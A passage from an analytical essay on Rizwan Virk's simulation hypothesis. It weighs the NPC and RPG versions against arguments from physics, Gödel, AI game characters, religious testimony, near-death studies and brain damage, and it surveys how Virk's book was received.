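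Simulating the planet would take the same energy whether players or programs live on it, so the result applies to both versions. It is a stronger objection to ancestor simulations, whose makers presumably live under physics like ours. Virk's game designers may live under different physics, because he thinks the rules outside the simulation can be as different from ours as ours are from those of a game with dragons.

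A second argument from 2025 concerns logic instead of energy. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Mir Faizal and co-authors argue that no purely algorithmic system can explain the universe. Virk gives the paper one line in *‘Simulation theory’ brings an AI twist out of ‘The Matrix’*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation. Faizal and co-authors treat a final theory of physics as a set of axioms from which an algorithm would derive everything, including space and time. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, provided an algorithm can list the axioms. Faizal and co-authors infer that no algorithm can derive every fact about the world, and that the world therefore cannot be a simulation, since every simulation is an algorithm.

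The argument is weak where it moves from what an algorithm can prove to what it can run. The Game of Life is a program in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out, yet the program runs on any laptop and can still work out each next step. A simulation of our world would likewise have to produce events without having to prove every truth about them.

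If the argument did work, it would rule out a computed world, and so both versions. Roger Penrose has made a narrower claim, also based on Gödel, that human understanding is not a computation. If Penrose is right, the NPC version is false, because it requires our minds to be programs. The RPG version could still be true, since its players think outside the computer and need it only for their surroundings.

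### Rendering for players or for programs

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, had already described rendering on demand for simulated people, although the rendering analogy seems to favour players because games draw pictures for people at screens. His simulator tracks what everyone believes, and when it sees that somebody is about to look through a microscope, it fills in the detail "on an as-needed basis". If something goes wrong, it can edit the witnesses' memories or go back a few seconds and try again.

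This might even be easier with NPCs, because their minds are data on the same machine and the simulator can read and change them directly. A player's mind is outside the machine, so the simulator could alter it only through whatever connects the player to the game. Hossenfelder asks what algorithm could pick out the conscious parts of a simulated world and predict what they are going to look at. Picking them out is easy in the RPG version, though, because the game has a record of who is logged in.

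Having players would also save computing power. Bostrom estimates that simulating a human brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, while our senses take in only about 10⁸ bits a second, which would take almost no computing power to simulate by comparison. If the players' minds exist outside the simulation, the simulator avoids what Bostrom thinks is the largest part of the computation, provided the avatars' brains only have to look right to surgeons and scanners. These considerations don't show which version is right, because each version makes some of the work easier and we don't know the simulator's computing power or methods.

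### The road to the simulation point

Virk's other engineering argument is that we are on the way to building such a world ourselves. He described his ten stages for Digital Trends in 2019. *What would it take to build a Matrix-level simulation of reality?* gives them the dates below, after a "stage 0" for text-only games. The last column sorts the stages by version, which Virk does not do.

| Stage | Technology | Virk's dates | Mainly serves |
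|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Text games, arcade games, graphical role-playing games, shared 3D worlds | 1970s–2000s | Both |
| 4 | Immersive virtual reality | 2010s–2020s | Players |
| 5 | Photorealistic augmented and mixed reality | 2020s | Players |
| 6 | Light fields (holograms without a headset) and 3D printing | 2010s–2020s | Players, if either |
| 7 | Mind interfaces | 2020s–? | Players |
| 8 | Implanted memories | 2030s–? | Players |
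| 9 | Artificial intelligence and NPCs | 2020s–2100? | NPCs |
| 10 | Downloadable consciousness | 2040s–2100? | Mostly NPCs |

Mind interfaces would send the game directly into the brain and read the player's intentions from it. Virk's examples include an experiment in which three people played the falling-block game *Tetris* together using brain signals, although one of them could not see the screen. For implanted memories, he cites a 2013 MIT study in which researchers gave mice false memories, which is far less than making a person forget an entire life and later remember it.

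Downloadable consciousness could support either version. Virk compares it to religious accounts in which a soul enters the body at birth and leaves at death, which would make it a technology for the players in the RPG version. But it would also require that a computer can host a mind, and the NPC version depends on that.

In 2019 Virk thought we were about halfway to the simulation point. VentureBeat's *The road to the simulation point* reports the same estimate, with stage 4 under way. Virk's 2021 article *Are we living in the Matrix?* puts the 2019 position between stages 4 and 5. By 2025 he had raised the estimate to more than two-thirds, or about 70 per cent, and he bases his probability that we are simulated on this figure. He also shortened his timetable, from 100 to 200 years at most in 2019 to within a century, and probably within 50 years, in 2025.

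A percentage is a poor measure of progress here because a better headset and a copied mind are hardly equal steps, and Virk himself says that we don't need every stage. A civilisation could fill its computers with NPCs without ever inventing a brain interface, so the NPC and RPG versions have different paths of development and could arrive centuries apart.

### Convincing characters

NPCs used to work from a dialogue tree, a fixed set of lines and replies that a writer had prepared. A language model let the inhabitants of the *Matrix Awakens* city answer whatever the player said. When the player told them they were in a video game, some said they wanted to hear more, and others said they had to get to work.

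The worlds, which designers used to build by hand, have improved as well. Google's Genie 3, released in August 2025, turns a typed description into a place the user can walk around. Virk says that if the user spray-paints a wall, the paint is still there when they come back. Bostrom expects simulators to work similarly, using generative AI to produce plausible impressions from a rough model of the surroundings. That makes Genie 3 a closer parallel than *Doom* to the kind of simulation Bostrom has in mind.

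Virk (2025), in *Is reality just a simulation?*, also points to the "prompt theory" clips and to Grok's AI companions, which are chatbots with animated bodies, as early signs of what is coming. The clips show how real a generated face and voice can seem, although someone asked for the denials in a prompt.

Virk proposes a "metaverse Turing test", which is harder than the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Virk's, you meet two characters inside a virtual world, one an NPC and the other an avatar controlled by a person. You can go dancing with them, swim, or explore a starship. If you still can't tell which is the NPC, the NPC passes. Virk said in 2025 that chatbots had more or less passed Turing's test but that no NPC had yet passed his.

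Passing Virk's test would show that a character behaves like a person. The NPC version also needs the character to have experiences. In 2003 Bostrom assumed only that a computer would be conscious if it copied the workings of a brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. He did not assume that behaving like a human is enough. An NPC that passed the test without feeling anything would not be a useful model of us, though it would still be a good companion for players in a world that mixes players and NPCs.

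## Testimony for an outside player, and how the book was received

Virk relies mostly on testimony for evidence that somebody outside the simulation is living our lives, because neither the statistics nor the physics has provided any. The testimony comes from scriptures, mystics, and people who nearly died.

Virk grew up in a Muslim household, though he says he was never particularly religious. In college he began to explore Hinduism and Buddhism, and later Sufism, the mystical tradition in Islam. He told Into the Impossible that his first name, Rizwan, belongs to the angel who guards the gate of heaven in Islam, as St Peter does in Christianity. He thinks the story describes a function rather than someone standing at a gate deciding who gets in, and he reads many religious texts this way. On his account, mystics perceived something real that they couldn't describe directly, so they compared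 it to objects their listeners knew, such as wheels, books and clothes. Modern listeners know video games, so a game may now be a better comparison.

### Scripture as a description of a game

Hindu and Buddhist texts describe the world as *maya*, usually translated from Sanskrit as "illusion". Virk retells a Hindu story in which Narada, a holy man, asks the god Vishnu to explain maya. Vishnu tells him to plunge into a pond. When he does, Narada becomes Sushila, the baby daughter of a king. She grows up, marries a prince, and loses her husband, father, brothers and son in a war between the two families. In despair she throws herself onto the funeral pyre. The fire turns into cool water, and Narada climbs out beside Vishnu, who asks which son he is mourning.

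In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers compared this story with Morty's life as Roy. The story is the best of Virk's parallels because Narada exists before Sushila's life begins, forgets who he is during it, and still exists when it ends.

Other texts contain parts of the same idea. The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, compares rebirth to changing clothes, and the Sufi poet Rumi calls the body the clothing of the soul. In The Conversation, Virk likens reincarnation to a player who keeps returning to the game as different characters. The Quran calls life in this world play and diversion, and contrasts it with the real life to come.

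Virk also finds the player's forgetting in several traditions. In Greek mythology, the dead forget their lives at the river Lethe, and Chinese mythology has a goddess of forgetfulness, Meng Po. In a Jewish story, the angel Lailah teaches an unborn child about its fate, then taps it on the upper lip at birth so it forgets everything.

Finally, many religions describe someone who keeps a record of people's deeds. In Islam, two angels write down each person's deeds, and on the Day of Judgement everyone must read their own book. The Hindu god of death has an accountant, Chitragupta, to make sure he sends souls to the right place. Virk suggests thinking of the recording angels as processes on a cloud server, saving everything to a database.

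### How much the agreement is worth

Virk describes two ways to explain these similarities. On the "sociological" view, the metaphors spread from one region to another and describe nothing real. On the "ontological" view, the mystics glimpsed the same reality. Virk doesn't choose between them in his 2025 article, and he says its comparisons work either way. If so, the comparisons aren't evidence for one view over the other.

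In interviews, Virk argues for the second view. He told Into the Impossible that if a thousand people go to China and come back with similar stories, there might be something there, even if one saw the mountains and another saw Shanghai. Travellers' reports are good evidence about China because many travellers went separately and anyone who doubted them could go and look. The religious witnesses are much less independent. Judaism, Christianity and Islam share many of their stories, and Buddhism began in India among people who already believed in rebirth. Virk himself suggests that Greek and Egyptian influences may have led Sufis to explore the idea of a life before birth.

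People can also arrive at the same idea separately without having seen the same thing, since everyone dreams and nobody remembers being born. A story about an angel who makes babies forget could come from that missing memory. In *Three Layers Down*, an essay on the body as an avatar, Tom Wellborn accepts that religions may keep reaching this picture because it is true, but says the reason may equally be that it is comforting.

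The traditions also disagree about the player. Most Buddhists deny a lasting self, so their dream has no dreamer waiting to wake up. In Advaita Vedanta, an influential school of Hindu philosophy, there is ultimately only one self, which would mean a single player with eight billion avatars. Many Muslim and Christian thinkers hold that the soul has no life before the body. Virk cites one of them, the medieval scholar Ibn al-Qayyim, who believed that the soul comes into existence after conception. But a player has to exist before its avatar, and Virk acknowledges that his definition of ensoulment implies this.

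One of Virk's quotations even suits the NPC version better than the RPG version. In a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, an angel writes down a person's deeds, livelihood and date of death before the soul enters the body. Theologians can reconcile this with free will, but a life written in advance sounds more like a game character's script than a player's choices. His comparison of God speaking the world into existence to a user typing a prompt fits both versions, since both kinds of world need a maker.

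The method also allows other metaphors. In the 1920s the Hindu monk Yogananda compared life to a film, in which the characters suffer but the actors do not. Virk regards this as an earlier update of the same idea, and expects newer technology to eventually provide better metaphors than video games. But if clothes, films and games can all describe the soul, a game's ability to do so is no evidence that we live in a computer simulation. On Virk's own scale from metaphor to literal simulation, these parallels belong near the metaphor end. Richard Carrier, a critic of simulation theory in general, calls it a "techno-redux" of maya and of idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. He complains that neither the old versions nor the new one explains why minds and the world have the particular complexity they do.

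### The life review

Virk's more recent witnesses are people who have had near-death experiences. Some describe a life review, which Raymond Moody identified in his 1975 book *Life After Life*. According to EBSCO's reference entry *Life Review*, they report a vivid replay of their lives that focuses on how their actions affected others, and many become less materialistic afterwards. Dannion Brinkley, whom Moody studied, said he relived every incident both as himself and as each person he had dealt with.

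This reminds Virk of a start-up he was involved with, whose software could replay a session of a game such as *World of Warcraft* in virtual reality from any position in the scene. A player who had shot somebody could put on a headset and experience the shooting from the victim's position. Virk argues that nothing in a purely physical world could replay a whole life like this, but that a simulation could have recorded it. He does not claim that virtual reality is the actual mechanism.

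The replay shows what the victim saw, but people who describe a full life review, including Brinkley, say they also felt what others felt. Such a review would, if anything, be easier to arrange in the NPC version, where everybody's feelings are data on the same machine, which could record them along with everything else. In the RPG version, other people's feelings belong to players outside the game, and the game would have to capture them through each player's connection.

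An NPC could watch the recording too, if the simulators kept its program running after its character died. An essay on simulation in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle raises the similar possibility that the love and contentment people report are another part of the simulation, meant to persuade them to go back for the next round. So even a genuine life review would not show that we are players.

### Checking the witnesses

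Virk said on Into the Impossible that he takes these reports seriously because people "end up seeing things that they could not have known". Earlier in the conversation, Keating had said that his friend Michael Shermer, a sceptic, asked such people factual questions, like who was in the operating room, and that none of them could answer. Keating's account is second-hand and gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence against the reports.

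Hospital studies are more useful. In 2001 the Dutch cardiologist Pim van Lommel and colleagues reported on 344 patients who had survived cardiac arrest. Sixty-two described a near-death experience, and only eight of those described a life review. The paper also includes a famous case in Virk's favour. A man who had been in a coma later recognised a nurse and said where the nurse had put his dentures during the resuscitation. But the nurse told this story afterwards, and nobody can now establish what the patient might have heard or felt.

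In a study published in 2023, Sam Parnia and colleagues tried a proper test of the kind of perception Virk describes. During resuscitations, a tablet computer showed images and headphones played the names of fruits. The study covered 567 cardiac arrests, but only 53 patients survived, and 28 of them were able to give interviews. Eleven had memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness. Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the fruits. With so few survivors, the study can't rule out such perception, but it doesn't support Virk's account.

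The same study found that brain activity compatible with consciousness sometimes returned up to an hour into resuscitation. A patient whose heart has stopped may therefore still have a brain that can produce an experience. The Tricycle essay favours a similar explanation, that the brain is trying to make sense of some of its systems shutting down or restarting. Wellborn is more sympathetic to the witnesses and thinks a few cases hold up under scrutiny, but he points out that every report comes from someone who is still alive and is reconstructing the experience afterwards.

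Culture seems to affect the details of near-death experiences. In 1986 Satwant Pasricha and Ian Stevenson described cases from India in which people said that messengers had taken them to someone with a book or papers, who found that they were the wrong person and sent them back. Virk could say that they met the same record-keeping system in a form familiar to them. But preventing this mistake is the job of Chitragupta, the Hindu god who records people's deeds, so people who grew up with stories about him may have dreamed of him.

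Virk also accepts stranger testimony. Ghosts that repeat the same scene might be old data that the computer hasn't yet cleared from its memory. People who remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s might have kept a memory from an earlier run of the simulation, or might be players who have played before. The first explanation would also work if these people were NPCs, and ordinary faulty memory would explain what they remember without a simulation. Virk objects that if one side in a court case could dismiss all the other side's evidence, there would never be any evidence. That is fair, but courts also cross-examine witnesses, and Parnia tried to do this with his hidden images and words.

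### A mind outside physical space

The RPG version has a better precedent in philosophy than in scripture. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) asked what would be true if our minds had always been connected to a simulated world. He answered that beings outside our space and time would have created the physical world, computation would underlie its physics, and our minds would also be outside that world, receiving information from our bodies and sending instructions back.

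The last part closely resembles René Descartes's view that a non-physical mind controls the body. Critics have long objected that such a mind could not move a physical arm. Chalmers replies that the Matrix shows one way it could. Neo's brain is outside the simulated city, and there is nothing mysterious about how signals pass between the two. A blog post, *The Matrix and Nonphysical Properties*, likewise concludes that dualism would, in a sense, be true for people in the Matrix.

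The mind in this picture need not be a soul. Neo's brain is ordinary tissue in its own world, and is "non-physical" only because it is not part of the simulation's physics. Chalmers says that whether there is an afterlife depends on what happens to the mind outside when the simulated body dies.

He also describes a complication for Virk. In some artificial-life programs, one set of rules runs the creatures' minds and another runs the physics of their world. If such creatures became scientists, they would find nothing in their bodies that did their thinking and would correctly conclude that their minds were somewhere else, but they would still be NPCs. The shopkeeper in *World of Warcraft* is a simple example, since nothing inside his head works out the price of a sword. So even proof that our minds were not in our brains would not show that we were players.

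### When the avatar's brain is damaged

Medical evidence suggests that our thinking depends on our brains. A player can still do long division after a troll hits their video game character on the head, but may not be able to after a blow to their own head. A stroke can take away a person's words, dementia can take away their memories, and an anaesthetic can stop their experience altogether. It is hard to see why any of this should happen if the thinking goes on outside the simulation.

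The usual reply is that the brain is an interface, like a radio. Damaging a radio distorts the music but doesn't affect the musicians. The psychologist William James defended a version of this idea in the 1890s. It explains blindness and paralysis well, since they would be like losing a game's screen or controller.

The RPG version has more trouble explaining changes in thought. A player whose screen goes dark is still awake and wondering what has happened, but patients who have had a general anaesthetic don't usually remember waiting in the dark. People who recover from delirium tend to describe confused thoughts, not clear ones that they couldn't express. A defender can say that the avatar's brain stores our memories, so the player's clear thoughts never reached it. But brain damage can also change someone's language, mood and judgement. If those also come from the avatar's brain, the player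 contributes very little to the person we know.

Chalmers suggests another arrangement, in which the avatar's simulated brain and the player's brain outside are always in matching states, so that each would produce the same behaviour. The avatar needs a brain at least because surgeons will sometimes open its skull. To keep the two brains matched after an injury to the avatar, the system would have to make the same change to the player's brain. That would explain every effect of brain damage. Chalmers notes that matching might also explain why people who die in the Matrix die outside it, but a player who dies with the avatar has no afterlife.

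Virk's best option is probably to say that the connection temporarily suppresses part of the player's mind while the avatar is injured and restores it when the game ends. He already needs a connection that can hide all the player's memories, so hiding a skill such as long division adds little. This is consistent, but it means that every injury has exactly the effect it would have if the brain did all the thinking, and the brain-only view explains the same facts without an extra mind.

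Near-death reports make the interface theory harder to defend. If slight brain damage clouds the player's mind, losing almost all blood flow to the brain should cloud it completely, yet people describe these experiences as unusually vivid. Perhaps the player is free once the connection breaks, as when someone takes off a headset. A defender would then have to explain why partial damage dulls the mind while total failure sharpens it, and how the memory gets back into the avatar's brain for the patient to report.

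### Reviews and interviews

Early reviews of the book were favorable. Kirkus Reviews praised the 2019 edition's clear prose and discussion of quantum mechanics. It predicted that the book would not convince most readers that they lived in the Matrix, but called it "unexpectedly persuasive".

Kenneth Rose's *The Simulation Hypothesis (Book Review)*, written for *Tarka*, was more enthusiastic, mainly about the religious material. Rose welcomed Virk's use of maya to answer the claim that the brain produces the mind, and hoped for a new science of spirituality that computer science, video games and meditation could confirm. But a game can show only that an illusory world is possible. A literal simulation is also an odd argument against materialism, since it needs a working computer in the world outside. Rose credited Virk's "freedom as an MIT computer scientist" to use ideas that academics often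 exclude, though Virk had no research post at MIT, which may have made him freer to use them.

Readers could mistake the Publishers Weekly review of Virk's 2021 book, *The Simulated Multiverse*, for a review of this one. The reviewer called the 2021 book an "eccentric head trip" and thought many readers would remain unconvinced.

Podcasters have given Virk more attention than reviewers have. The host of The Jordan Harbinger Show said the theory struck him as a little "crackpot" at first but turned out not to be. Armchair Expert, another popular podcast, lists the NPC and RPG versions among the topics of its interview. Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions interviewed Virk for *Mysticism and the Simulation Hypothesis*, an October 2025 episode of its *Pop Apocalypse* series. The episode introduced him as one of the hypothesis's leading theorists and covered reincarnation, out-of-body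 experiences and angels. These interviews show that people find the subject interesting, but inviting Virk to talk doesn't mean endorsing his ideas.

Most of the sceptical writing concerns simulation claims in general. Current Affairs' *Unfortunately We Are Not Living in a “Simulation”* (2022) calls the idea a dangerous new religious belief that gives people a reason to abandon the physical world and live online. In The Skeptic's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* (October 2026), the magazine's editor, Michael Marshall, compares the idea to Plato's cave and Descartes's demon, and his headline targets "the billionaires of Big Tech".

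The notes for *No, We Don't Live in a F-ing Simulation*, a February 2025 episode of the podcast Our Opinions Are Correct, cite Virk for the suggestion that strange physics might be a sign of a simulation. They also describe anyone who would trap us in one as "a total sociopath". This objection is stronger against the NPC version, since players in the RPG version might have agreed to take part. Virk answers that suffering doesn't rule out a simulation, because people simulate pandemics and other disasters to learn how to prevent them. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that the simulators would be cruel.

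Virk thinks scientists who call the hypothesis a religion are doing "boundary work", a sociologist's term for attempts to keep rivals out of science. Some of them may be, but he calls the hypothesis a "new technoscientific religious narrative" in the title of his own 2025 article, so he has little basis for objecting to the comparison.

Academic philosophers do not seem to have adopted the names "NPC version" and "RPG version". Virk cites only his own work for them in that article. Philosophers do recognise the distinction, which Chalmers drew in 2003, sixteen years before Virk's book. In *Reality+*, Chalmers calls wholly simulated people "pure sims" and biological people connected to a simulation "biosims". Virk's names are easier for video game players to remember, but so far they have spread mainly through his own writing and interviews.
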